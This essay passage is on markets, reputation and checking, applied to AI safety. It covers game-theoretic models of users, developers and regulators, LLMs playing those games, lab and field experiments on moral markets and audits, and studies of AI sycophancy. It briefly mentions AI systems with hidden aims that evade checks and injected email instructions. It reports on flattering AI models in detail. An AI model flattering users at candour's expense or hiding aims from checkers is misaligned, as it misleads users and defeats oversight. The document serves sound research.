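| Safety costs 4 instead of 2 | 40% | 5% |
| A check costs 2 instead of 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Suppliers pay a fine of 10 when a buyer catches them | 10% | 5% |
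| Checks miss half of all unsafe products | 40% | 10% |
| Outsiders bear 15 of the 20 in harm | 20% | 20% |

Doubling the cost of safety doubles checking but leaves the unsafe share unchanged. Reducing the alignment tax in this game therefore mostly saves buyers the trouble of checking. A fine that depends on buyers catching the supplier has a similar effect, because buyers respond to the lower risk by checking less. Halving *k*, the cost of a check, would halve the unsafe share. As the last row shows, buyers check only as much as their own losses justify, which is another reason why markets protect outsiders poorly.

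In this game, no safe suppliers survive if *c* exceeds *π*, because they lose money on every sale, no matter how many buyers check. None survive either if checks catch fewer than 20 percent of unsafe products, because even if every buyer checked, an unsafe supplier would keep more than 80 percent of its sales and earn more than a safe supplier's 8. If an AI system rarely expresses a hidden aim, checks could well catch it less than 20 percent of the time.

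### Why the mixture keeps moving

The two percentages describe a balance, but nothing in the game necessarily brings the market to it. In the usual mathematical description, the replicator dynamic, a strategy grows in proportion to how common it is and how much more it earns than the alternative. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, use a form of it for populations with two strategies each, and applied to the checking game it gives

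$$\dot q = q(1-q)(20u-1), \qquad \dot u = u(1-u)(2-10q)$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. Suppose few buyers check and few suppliers are unsafe. Cutting corners pays, so unsafe suppliers multiply. Once they exceed 5 percent, checking starts to spread, but unsafe suppliers go on gaining until 20 percent of buyers check. Then they decline. Checking continues to spread until the unsafe share is back below 5 percent, and only after that do buyers relax. By the time checking has fallen to 20 percent, unsafe suppliers are rare, and the cycle starts again.

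The market never spirals in towards the balance because the equations keep one quantity constant:

$$q^{2}(1-q)^{8}\,u\,(1-u)^{19}$$

This quantity is largest at *q* = 20 percent and *u* = 5 percent. A market that starts elsewhere has a smaller value, which stays constant, so the market moves around that point in a closed loop. If half the buyers check at the start and 5 percent of suppliers are unsafe, the share of buyers who check later falls to about 4 percent, and the unsafe share swings between roughly 0.3 and 20 percent. The unsafe share still averages 5 percent over a full cycle, but that matters little if a single bad phase can do irreversible damage.

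Frank's population does settle, because his cooperators know the current share of defectors and respond to it at once. Buyers in the checking game learn more slowly, by copying others who did well, and this delay produces the cycle. Up-to-date public figures on how many AI products fail could therefore steady a market, even without information about individual suppliers. Other learning rules can make the cycles shrink or grow, so the exact cycles matter less than the tendency to overshoot.

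Frequency dependence can also reinforce honesty. Sliwka (2007) adds conformists to a population of people who are steadfastly fair or steadfastly selfish. Conformists behave fairly only if they believe that enough of the steadfast people are fair. A small shift in that belief can change the conduct of a large group, and a population may stay mostly fair or mostly selfish for a long time. Close supervision can backfire because conformists may take it as a sign that selfishness is normal. An industry whose firms copy one another's safety standards might behave more like Sliwka's conformists than the suppliers in the checking game.

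### Users, developers and regulators

Alalawi and colleagues extend this approach to AI with three populations. Users adopt AI systems or refuse them, developers build safe systems at an extra cost of 0.5 or skip the precautions, and regulators pay to enforce the rules or don't enforce them. A user gains 4 from adopting a safe system and some fraction of that, possibly negative, from adopting an unsafe one. Each adoption also brings the developer 4 and the regulator 4 in funding. Regulators that enforce the rules fine unsafe developers 1.5.

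In the basic version of the model, regulation collapses. Regulators receive funding based on adoption whether or not they enforce the rules, so they stop spending money on enforcement. Developers then stop paying for safety because nobody fines them, and raising the fine makes no difference. Users adopt unsafe systems if they still benefit from them, and otherwise adopt nothing.

One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. In simulations with a reward of 1.5 after the cost of punishing and an enforcement cost of 0.5, some starting points still lead to a market without adoption. From others, all users come to trust AI, and the model turns into the checking game with regulators as the checkers. Regulators do equally well whether or not they enforce when 0.5/1.5, or a third, of developers are unsafe. Developers do equally well being safe or unsafe when a third of regulators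 enforce. The shares of unsafe developers and enforcing regulators cycle around that point, because regulators lose their reward when there are no unsafe developers left to catch.

Alalawi and colleagues find a better outcome when users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record. A lax regulator then loses its funding of 4, so it has a reason to enforce the rules even when every developer is safe. In simulated populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, users come to trust AI, regulators enforce the rules and developers build safely as long as enforcement costs little, regardless of the reward for catching offenders.

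If there are too few of these discerning users, nobody has a reason to go first. With an enforcement cost of 0.5, regulators of an entirely safe industry need at least an eighth of users to adopt on these terms (0.5/4 = 12.5 percent). Developers need at least a third, even if all regulators enforce, because the fine of 1.5 applies only when somebody adopts the system.

If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding of 4 it protects, conditional trust no longer leads to safe systems. If unsafe systems are somewhat useful, conditional trust can also leave users worse off, because they refuse products that would have benefited them. Alalawi and colleagues consider high enforcement costs plausible because testing frontier models takes scarce expertise and a lot of computing power. They recommend public investment in testing capacity.

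The model assumes that everyone learns the regulator's record, without effort, before deciding. Users cannot choose between developers, so a safe firm never wins customers from an unsafe one. Nobody's payoff includes harm to outsiders, and firms cannot move to a laxer jurisdiction. Whether real regulators respond to their reputations as they do in the model is an empirical question.

### Trust as checking less

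Judging whether someone is trustworthy takes effort in real life, and people save effort by trusting. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) defines trust as checking a partner's conduct less often. In its simulations, a strategy that switches to occasional checks after a partner has behaved well for a while succeeds in many kinds of social dilemma. It competes well with strategies that always cooperate or always defect, and even with one that builds up trust in order to exploit it. The model assumes that lost trust never returns, so a betrayer may lose more in the model than among forgiving partners.

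*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to repeated dealings between users and AI developers. Each developer is either safe or unsafe throughout, and each user follows one of five strategies over ten rounds. Some users always adopt, some never adopt, and some check every round and stop adopting after bad conduct. The other two types check every round at first and then only a quarter of the time, one after seeing three rounds of good conduct and the other after three rounds of bad conduct.

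The average payoffs per round below assume a benefit of 4 to each side from adopting a safe system, a safety cost of 0.5, a penalty of 0.1 for unsafe developers and a cost of 0.1 per check.

| User's strategy | User, safe developer | Safe developer | User, unsafe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4.00 | 3.50 | −0.80 | 3.90 |
| Never adopt | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round | 3.90 | 3.50 | −0.18 | 0.39 |
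| Check less after good conduct | 3.95 | 3.50 | −0.18 | 0.39 |
| Check less after bad conduct | 3.90 | 3.50 | −0.13 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer earns 0.4 more than a safe one from each blind user but loses most of its income from users who check, because they leave after the first round. If everyone else adopts blindly, about 11 percent of users with any of the checking strategies are enough to make safety more profitable, which can also protect the users who don't check.

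But checking lowers the minority's payoff, while blind users get the same safety without checking. If each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.1, a user who checks less after good conduct does better than a blind adopter once about 7 percent of developers are unsafe. If each check lowers it by 0.5, the threshold is about 52 percent.

In the simulations, developers quickly become safe when checks are cheap, even though the penalty is lower than the cost of safety. When each check costs 0.5, safety and vigilance rise and fall in cycles. At a cost of 1.0, users adopt without checking, developers exploit them, and adoption collapses.

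Bashir and colleagues identify three simple outcomes that can last. Users refuse unsafe AI if it does them net harm. They adopt it if it is still somewhat useful and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety. Or they adopt safe AI, which is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. In their equations, checking by users cannot make safety permanent on its own, because once all developers are safe, users who trust without checking gradually displace those who check. When checking takes few resources, though, this happens slowly because the users who skip it gain only a small advantage.

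Bashir and colleagues also modeled users and developers that learn from their own trial and error instead of copying others. These learners occasionally experiment, so a few users keep checking even when it seems pointless, and safe development survives higher monitoring costs. At a cost of 2 per check, 56 percent of developers were still safe when learners chose at random 10 percent of the time, but safety collapsed when they did so 1 percent of the time. A regulator could imitate this effect by always paying for a few random audits, even in years when nothing seems wrong.

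Two assumptions make the results look better than they should. First, unsafe developers are penalised even when their users never check, so someone else must be detecting the breach. In the checking game, a fine that depended on buyers' checks did not reduce the unsafe share at all. Second, developers cannot change their conduct, so none can behave well for three rounds and then exploit a user who now checks less. Real sellers can do this, and less checking of trusted sellers also causes problems in simulated markets of AI agents.

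### Investigators and their incentives

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, investigative media can do the checking when it is too burdensome for individual users. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds regulators to the model, and commentators such as journalists can investigate either developers or regulators. A commentator who makes a recommendation without investigating is wrong with a fixed probability, usually one half. Correct advice improves the commentator's reputation, and wrong advice damages it. Users either follow the recommendations or never adopt AI.

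When commentators investigate developers, an unsafe developer sells nothing. Safe development is then profitable once an eighth of users follow the commentators' advice, because a sale is worth 4 and safety costs 0.5. Regulators have nothing to do, so they stop enforcing. When commentators investigate regulators instead, developers are safe only if a good report brings the regulator enough funding to cover enforcement and the fine exceeds the developer's cost of safety. Investigating developers therefore looks more robust because it depends on fewer conditions, provided commentators can find out what goes on inside a company.

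This arrangement is most likely to fail when commentators earn too little to justify investigating. If all users follow the advice, an investigation is worthwhile when its cost is less than the probability of a wrong guess multiplied by the reputation at stake. If a commentator gains 4 for being right and loses 1 for being wrong, the reputation at stake is 5. When guesses are wrong half the time, that commentator will spend up to 2.5 on an investigation. If an investigation costs 5, the reputation at stake must exceed 10. Otherwise, factual reporting tends to collapse and unsafe development increases.

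Treating the probability of error as fixed is a problem, because a commentator who recommended every system without investigating would be wrong only as often as developers were unsafe. With the same stakes of 5 and an investigation cost of 0.5, investigating would be worthwhile only while more than 10 percent of developers were unsafe. Commentators would therefore investigate less as the industry improved, and the cycle of the checking game would return, with journalists doing the checking instead of buyers.

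In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) observe that most models of AI development describe a race with a single winner, although open and proprietary systems may coexist in different niches. They also call for research on how public scandals change developers' incentives. They claim that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. If so, *L* is large, and buyers will start checking suppliers even when few are unsafe. The three models that include both users and developers share many assumptions, and The Anh Han of Teesside University co-wrote all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

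### Language models in the same roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (April 2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the user–developer–regulator game. In each game, one model played all three roles, and the players did not communicate. The instructions described the situation and listed the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' model.

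In single-round games without information about the regulator's record, GPT-4o mostly refused to trust AI when playing the user, whereas theory had predicted that users would often adopt AI even though developers and regulators both cut corners. As the regulator, it enforced the rules more often when the reward for catching offenders was higher, which fits the theory.

Conditional trust made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant, even when enforcement was expensive. Mistral Large's players tended towards trust and compliance without conditional trust, but with it, users stopped trusting and developers and regulators stopped complying, even when enforcement was cheap and theory predicted success.

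Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o began cooperatively and then became less cooperative, while the users it played remained distrustful. The players in Mistral Large's games became less cooperative at first but recovered after a few rounds. When Buscemi and colleagues assigned personalities, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, most of both models' games in the conditional-trust setting ended in distrust and non-compliance.

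Balabanova and colleagues ran single rounds of the media game with the same two models. Commentators usually investigated when correct advice improved their reputation enough. In the version where commentators' target was developers, developers mostly built safe systems. Regulators never enforced in that version, as theory predicts. Developers were less careful when commentators investigated regulators instead.

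These games are a poor test of whether selection favours trustworthiness, because nothing in them reproduces or dies out. A language model is given a list of payoffs and picks an option, and its choice may reflect its training text about technology companies and regulators as much as the payoffs, as Buscemi and colleagues suspect. Both models are also several generations old. Still, their disagreement means that a forecast of how AI agents will respond to a rule may depend on which model runs the agents.

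Buscemi and colleagues also point out that compliance could become a selling point, and that this competitive advantage would then offset much of its cost. Their payoffs don't include this advantage. Users accept or reject AI as a whole, so no developer can gain by being safer than its rivals. A safer or more honest seller's gain depends on how much people will pay for honesty when they can choose between sellers.

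## What people pay for honesty: laboratory experiments and older markets

In a laboratory market in Zurich, buyers paid up to 5 units extra for a product, worth 50 to them, that spared a stranger a loss of 60. Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, used this market to test whether people will pay for a constraint that protects somebody else. Reputation theory leaves open whether buyers will pay an honesty premium to protect an outsider, and Shleifer doubted that they would.

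Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, who kept their roles for 24 rounds. Every seller offered one product and chose its price and type. The harmful type cost nothing to make, but each sale took 60 units of money from a bystander. The fair type cost 10 to make and harmed nobody. Buyers chose in random order from the offers that remained. They could not recognise a seller from an earlier round, so reputation played no part. If everybody had cared only about money, sellers would have sold only the harmful type, at a price of zero.

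The fair product took 44 percent of sales, and its share did not decline significantly over time. Buyers paid 2.7 units more for it than for the harmful product in the first six rounds and 4.8 units more in the last six. The later premium covered only about half of the extra production cost, so a fair seller ended up earning about 5 units less per sale than a harmful one. Unless fair products were also easier to sell, sellers were not recovering the value overhead, and it lasted because some of them accepted the loss. Competition could not drive them out, because sellers in the experiment could not grow or go bankrupt.

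Bartling and Weber also ran three variants, with 517 participants across the whole study. In one, they added two more sellers. Prices fell and the fair product's share rose to 54 percent, though the increase could be due to chance. They tentatively suggest that buyers who paid less overall had more to spend on avoiding harm to the bystander. In Shleifer's example, competition makes shoemakers less ethical by making them poorer, but here it left buyers with more money. Bartling, Valero and Weber later varied buyers' incomes directly and found that higher incomes increased the share of responsible purchases.

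In the other two variants, buyers saw only prices until they clicked a button to reveal which products were harmful. They clicked 73 percent of the time when it was free and 42 percent of the time when it cost 1 unit. The fair share was about 40 percent in both cases. The self-interested buyers in the checking game would never pay to discover a harm that falls entirely on outsiders, but the real buyers often did. However, their check cost only 2 percent of the product's value and was always right, while checking how an AI system treats outsiders is much harder.

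The result also depends on where the buyers live. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) added a comparison with China in the published version of the study. In an interview with Le Goff in *Sustainable Consumption*, Bartling put the fair product's share at 15 to 20 percent in China and about half in Switzerland.

Conversation can change these shares greatly. In experiments with 2,457 people and 187 markets, Bartling, Valero and colleagues gave participants eight minutes of electronic chat (*Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior*, 2022). When participants chatted before learning their roles, the fair product's share rose by roughly 50 percentage points in both countries, and in Switzerland it took nearly the whole market. Leaving the bystanders out of the conversation made little difference. The chat seemed to work mainly by convincing people that others cared about the harm and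 would act on it, much as Sliwka's conformists behave fairly if they expect others to.

The effect disappeared when people could opt out of the chat or leave early, even though most still took part. People can also opt out of public debate about AI products, so it may change purchases less than the other results suggest.

### Whether trading erodes morals

If trading itself made people care less, demand for responsible products would shrink as markets grew. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reported evidence that trading has this effect on people. In the experiment, 787 participants in Bonn could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. Of those who decided alone, 45.9 percent took 10 euros and let the mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over 20 euros, which they received only if they agreed on a split and the mouse died. Among the sellers in these pairs, 72.2 percent were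 willing to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that the people deciding alone were the ones in a typical market, since a shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces fixed prices and doesn't bargain. They also pointed out that the share of mice that died was almost the same when people decided alone (45.9 percent) as when they bargained (47.7 percent).

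Falk and Szech replied that a deal needs two willing people. If 45.9 percent are willing, chance alone would pair two of them only 21.1 percent of the time, so they argued that the bargainers must have become less scrupulous. Breyer and Weimann answered that 21.1 percent is too low, because someone who would accept 5 euros can make a deal with someone who wants 15. Breyer and Weimann's arithmetic is right, but the correct figure depends on everyone's minimum price.

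A simpler explanation is that the people deciding alone chose once, while the bargainers played ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition in an experiment with 666 participants. The victim was a leprosy patient in India rather than a mouse, and the patient would lose a donation of 60 Swiss francs for surgery if a participant took the money. The table gives the share of people willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

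| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made no difference in a single round, and its effect over ten rounds was small enough to be due to chance. Repetition made a large difference, partly because the ten-round figures count anyone who accepted 10 francs or less even once. About 60 percent of the people who decided alone ten times changed their minimum price. Nine in ten of these people went as low as 10 francs in at least one round, but only 42 percent stayed that low throughout. A seller's average conduct can therefore look much better than its worst, which matters to a buyer who could be ruined by a single breach.

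Moral restraint largely disappeared in a market where every trader was replaceable. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman let people trade for profit at the expense of donations for measles vaccines. In one version, each trader could exchange only one unit, so someone who abstained could reduce the total harm. In another, any trader could serve the entire market, so abstaining achieved nothing if others stepped in. In the second version, 83 percent of participants attempted trades that earned them very little and did relatively large harm, compared with 16 percent in the first. Total trade in the second version was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish people would have produced.

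Participants in both versions considered this trade about equally inappropriate, so only their willingness to follow their standards had changed. The main cause was the belief that someone else would make the trade anyway. Participants traded more when they believed this, and also when the experimenters showed them results from earlier sessions that made the belief more likely. Selection of the least scrupulous traders mattered less. Harmful trade was just as extensive when Ziegler and colleagues grouped people with similar, middling moral preferences.

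Software sellers resemble the traders who could serve the whole market. A company that refuses a harmful request may expect the customer to get the same help elsewhere, particularly if a capable model is free to download. The temptation to comply is weaker when only a few firms have the capability, because one refusal can then make a difference.

The broadest test, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), suggests that competition slightly worsens moral behaviour on average. Forty-five research teams each designed an experiment on the question, and 18,123 people took part. About half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity or donations. The average decline was about 0.09 standard deviations, but the true effect varied between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If these effects follow a bell curve,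 competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A single experiment, however striking, is therefore weak evidence about markets in general.

### Partners who can leave

People have a stronger reason to be generous if their partners can leave. In *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (2011), David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis studied 785 people playing a game in online networks. In each round, a participant could pay 50 units per neighbour to give each of them 100. Cooperation declined over time when the network was fixed or when the experimenters reshuffled it at random. Cooperation persisted when participants could frequently drop neighbours and form new ties, because they cut off those who gave nothing.

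This result supports the partner-choice models, but occasional opportunities to change partners were not enough, so partner choice may not be enough in markets where switching suppliers takes months. Participants could also see clearly what their neighbours had done, whereas an eBay buyer has to rely on strangers' reports.

### What a good name is worth on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured the value of a good record using sales by co-author John Swanson, an established dealer in vintage postcards. Swanson had a score of more than 2,000, the number of buyers who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively. He prepared matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly assigned one of each pair to be sold under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities. The goods, service and starting prices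 were the same, so buyers had no reason to prefer the established seller except his record.

Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more to the established seller. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to +19 percent. He also sold 63 percent of his lots, compared with 56 percent for the new identities. Some of the premium may have come from returning customers who knew him personally. Counting each bidder once per lot, people who had rated him before the experiment made up 24 percent of the bidders on his lots and 11 percent on the new identities' lots.

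At the median price of 14.99 dollars, the premium is worth about 1.23 dollars. A dealer who took the payment and kept the cards could gain as much as the premium on a dozen honest sales. But Swanson typically listed dozens of items a week, so his premiums would soon add up to more than the gain from one theft, provided that cheating ruined his reputation.

A second experiment casts doubt on that condition. Resnick and colleagues bought goods from three of the new identities and left one or two complaints about each, saying that an item was not as described or in worse condition than advertised. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs, listing one lot in each pair under a seller with complaints and the other under a seller without. The complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

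Buyers had good reason to take such complaints seriously. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71 percent of sales led to a neutral or negative rating when the seller had a clean record, compared with 2.5 percent when the seller had one previous neutral or negative rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that buyers looked only at the overall score on the sale page, which a single complaint hardly changed, and didn't click through to the comments.

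eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings beside the score in 2003. Resnick and colleagues cite work by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after that change. The detection rate in reputation models therefore depends on how prominently a marketplace displays a breach, as well as on whether somebody notices it. A long safety report that few customers read may do as little for a careful AI company as the comments page did for honest eBay sellers.

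In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Cabral and Hortaçsu followed individual eBay sellers over time and found that a seller's weekly sales typically grew by 5 percent before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived faster but had much less impact. Reputation therefore does most to discourage the first offence, because a seller who has already lost a clean record has less to protect.

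They also found signs of cheating near the end of a seller's career. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Reputation theory predicts this for sellers who expect no further business, but a run of complaints may also cause a seller to leave.

An AI company that retires one model still wants customers for the next, so protecting its brand gives it a reason to behave well until the old model is retired. A company that is running out of money, or an anonymous operator of an AI agent, has less to lose by behaving badly.

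### Grades and labels

Some shoppers will pay more for coffee when a fair-trade label tells them that buying it benefits other people. For *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira ran an experiment in 26 stores of an American grocery chain. Sales of the two most popular bulk coffees rose by almost 10 percent when they carried a fair-trade label instead of a generic one. With the fair-trade label on both, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when the stores raised its price by 8 percent, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30 percent when its price rose by 9 percent.

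The shoppers were spending their own money in an ordinary shop, so this is better evidence of real demand than the laboratory markets. It also shows why an average willingness to pay can mislead, since buyers of the cheaper coffee wanted the label only when it was nearly free. The experiment measured demand for the label but could not establish how much the growers gained from it. Similarly, people could buy an AI product because it has a safety certificate without making anybody safer.

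Restaurant hygiene grades were for years a leading example of information that makes businesses safer. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene inspection results as letter grades in 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

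Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed the health effect in a 2019 reanalysis. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. With better data, they found the same apparent improvement in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. Diners may still have responded to the grades, but higher scores and more responsive customers don't prove that food became safer, and better scores on AI safety tests need the same caution.

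### When customers want the cheat

Some customers prefer a dishonest seller. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, published in 2013, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. The owner of a car that fails must pay for repairs, while everybody nearby breathes the pollution from a car that passes when it shouldn't. Most owners therefore benefit from a lenient garage.

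Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Price restrictions made it hard for garages to compete by charging less for a test, so leniency was one of the few ways left to attract customers. Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from patterns in the pass rates and did not observe it directly, but the volume of data makes an innocent explanation less likely.

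These customers were well informed and free to leave, two conditions that protect buyers in most reputation models but made things worse here. A garage known for strictness would lose trade to one known for passing every vehicle, so garages had reason to protect a reputation for leniency. In the formula from the first section, *s* was close to zero and *l* was large. Better information about garages would not have helped, because it would have led more drivers to the lenient ones.

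Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their environmental auditors, who reported the plants' pollution to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the existing system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

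For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors checked the auditors' work by repeating some measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. Auditors under these rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard. The plants responded by polluting less.

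Plant operators still did not want a strict auditor, but they could no longer choose a lenient one. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Independent payment meant auditors no longer had to fear losing a client, and repeated measurements made them more likely to be caught misreporting. A reform that changed only who pays might achieve less.

### Who is harmed, who can tell and who pays

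The markets that rewarded honesty differed from those that rewarded cheating mainly in whom the product could harm, what the customer could see, and whether the checker depended on someone who wanted a favourable result. Customers were not especially virtuous or wicked in either kind of market.

| Market | Who bears the harm | What the customer can see | Who pays the checker | What customers favoured |
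|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay postcards | The buyer | The seller's rating | Nobody; earlier buyers volunteer ratings | An established record |
| Los Angeles restaurants | The diner | A grade in the window | Not the diner; county inspectors set the grade | Better hygiene, according to Jin and Leslie |
| Fair-trade coffee | Growers | A label | Companies that use the label | The label, if the price stayed low enough |
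| New York emissions tests | People who breathe the air | Whether the car passed | The car's owner | Leniency |
| Gujarat pollution audits | People exposed to the pollution | The auditor's report | The plant, before the reform | Reports of compliance |

Coffee is the exception among the cases of third-party harm. Shoppers wanted to help the growers and the label showed them how, whereas drivers bought a test because the law required it. Customers who want to protect themselves or someone they care about have a reason to prefer an accurate checker, but those who need a certificate only to satisfy a regulator may prefer whoever issues it most easily. An AI company that needs a safety audit before it can sell is in the drivers' position, even if its managers care about safety, because a strict auditor can delay a release.

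Caring about a harm is not enough to make customers pay to avoid it if they believe their choice makes no difference. A coffee drinker can think of each purchase as helping someone, while a trader in Ziegler and colleagues' largest markets could expect others to do the harm anyway. Companies that buy AI systems may reason like those traders when the danger comes from the industry as a whole, because one company's decision to buy from a safer developer does little to slow a race among the other developers.

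The trustworthy choice was easier in these experiments than it would be with AI. Bartling and Weber's buyers knew that a harmful purchase would take exactly 60 units from one person, and the experimenters guaranteed that the descriptions were true. An AI buyer may face a small, disputed chance of a very large harm, with most of the evidence coming from the supplier. The premium that buyers paid in the experiments to avoid a known harm cannot be scaled up to estimate what an AI buyer would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

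An eBay buyer can inspect the postcards when they arrive, so thousands of ratings are real evidence of the dealer's honesty. Thousands of satisfied users may know nothing about an AI system's rare failures, and a new version can behave differently from the one they rated. The dealer also built a reputation through many small sales, in which an early mistake did little harm. When a harm occurs once and cannot be reversed, customers have no later sale in which to punish the seller.

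The Gujarat reform depended on having something definite to measure. A second inspector could visit the same chimney, take a reading and compare it with the auditor's. A second auditor can also repeat tests for some AI failures, such as leaking private data or obeying instructions hidden in an email. There is no agreed test, however, for whether an AI has a hidden aim. Paying both auditors independently would remove their reason to lie about what they found, but both could still miss the aim.

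## What AI users choose when candour and flattery compete

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of candour. It is a useful test of the demand for honesty because the person who chooses the product also suffers when it misleads. Someone who asks an AI system whether to quit a job bears the consequences of bad advice, whereas drivers who wanted lenient emissions tests left the pollution to other people.

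The harm from flattery can be hard to notice, however. A person who never apologises after a quarrel won't find out what an apology would have achieved, so candour about personal matters is largely a credence trait, one that users can't judge even after experiencing it. Suppose a flattering answer gives the user a dollar's worth of pleasure, and acting on it costs 5 dollars on average. A user who traces only a tenth of such losses to the system will count 50 cents of cost against the dollar of pleasure and still prefer the flattering system. In this example, flattery drives users away only if they trace more than a fifth of their losses to it.

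### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average.

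Cheng and colleagues then tested how people respond to such approval. In two studies, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In a live study, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as justified for half the group and as unjustified for the other half.

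People in the live study rated the approving version's answers about 9 percent higher in quality. They trusted it 8 to 9 percent more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They were also 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects on judgement were larger in the hypothetical studies. Part of this harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who has no say in which AI system the user consults.

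Participants don't seem to have recognised the flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people described the approving and disapproving versions as objective or fair about equally often.

This evidence about demand is weaker than it looks. The alternative to flattery was a system that condemned the user, so participants may have disliked condemnation more than they liked flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also reported only their intentions and never had to choose between systems.

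In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with three unlabelled systems: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic system, compared with the third expected by chance.

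People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, and found it easier to talk to than the challenging system. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging system more often praised its objectivity. The other 45.4 percent would be a large market for a candid product, but these participants had just compared three answers to the same problem, and a customer who sees only one answer has much less information for judging it.

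### How much flattery people want

People ask for truthfulness more often than for any other quality in AI, according to an international survey cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026). The paper's own experiments suggest that people don't always enjoy it. They used four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, a default version with no special instructions, and two versions instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

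In one study, 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with an objective, default or sycophantic version of an AI model. The objective version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The sycophantic versions did no better than the default. In a separate automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, while the default did so 60 percent of the time and the strongly sycophantic version 9 percent.

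The people rating the objective version never saw this advantage. It also did not appear in a second study, in which 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions and the final drafts were of similar quality. Candour therefore lowered approval without a benefit that users could see, at least on undemanding tasks. The objective version may also have sounded colder. If its tone was the problem, a warmer one might recover some of the lost approval without reducing accuracy.

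Flattery above the usual level may even put users off. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had about 1,500 people each make ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants discussed most of these with a chatbot for about three minutes. In the default version, which imitated products such as ChatGPT, 62 percent of the chatbot's points supported what the participant was already leaning towards. The share was 77 percent in a more sycophantic version.

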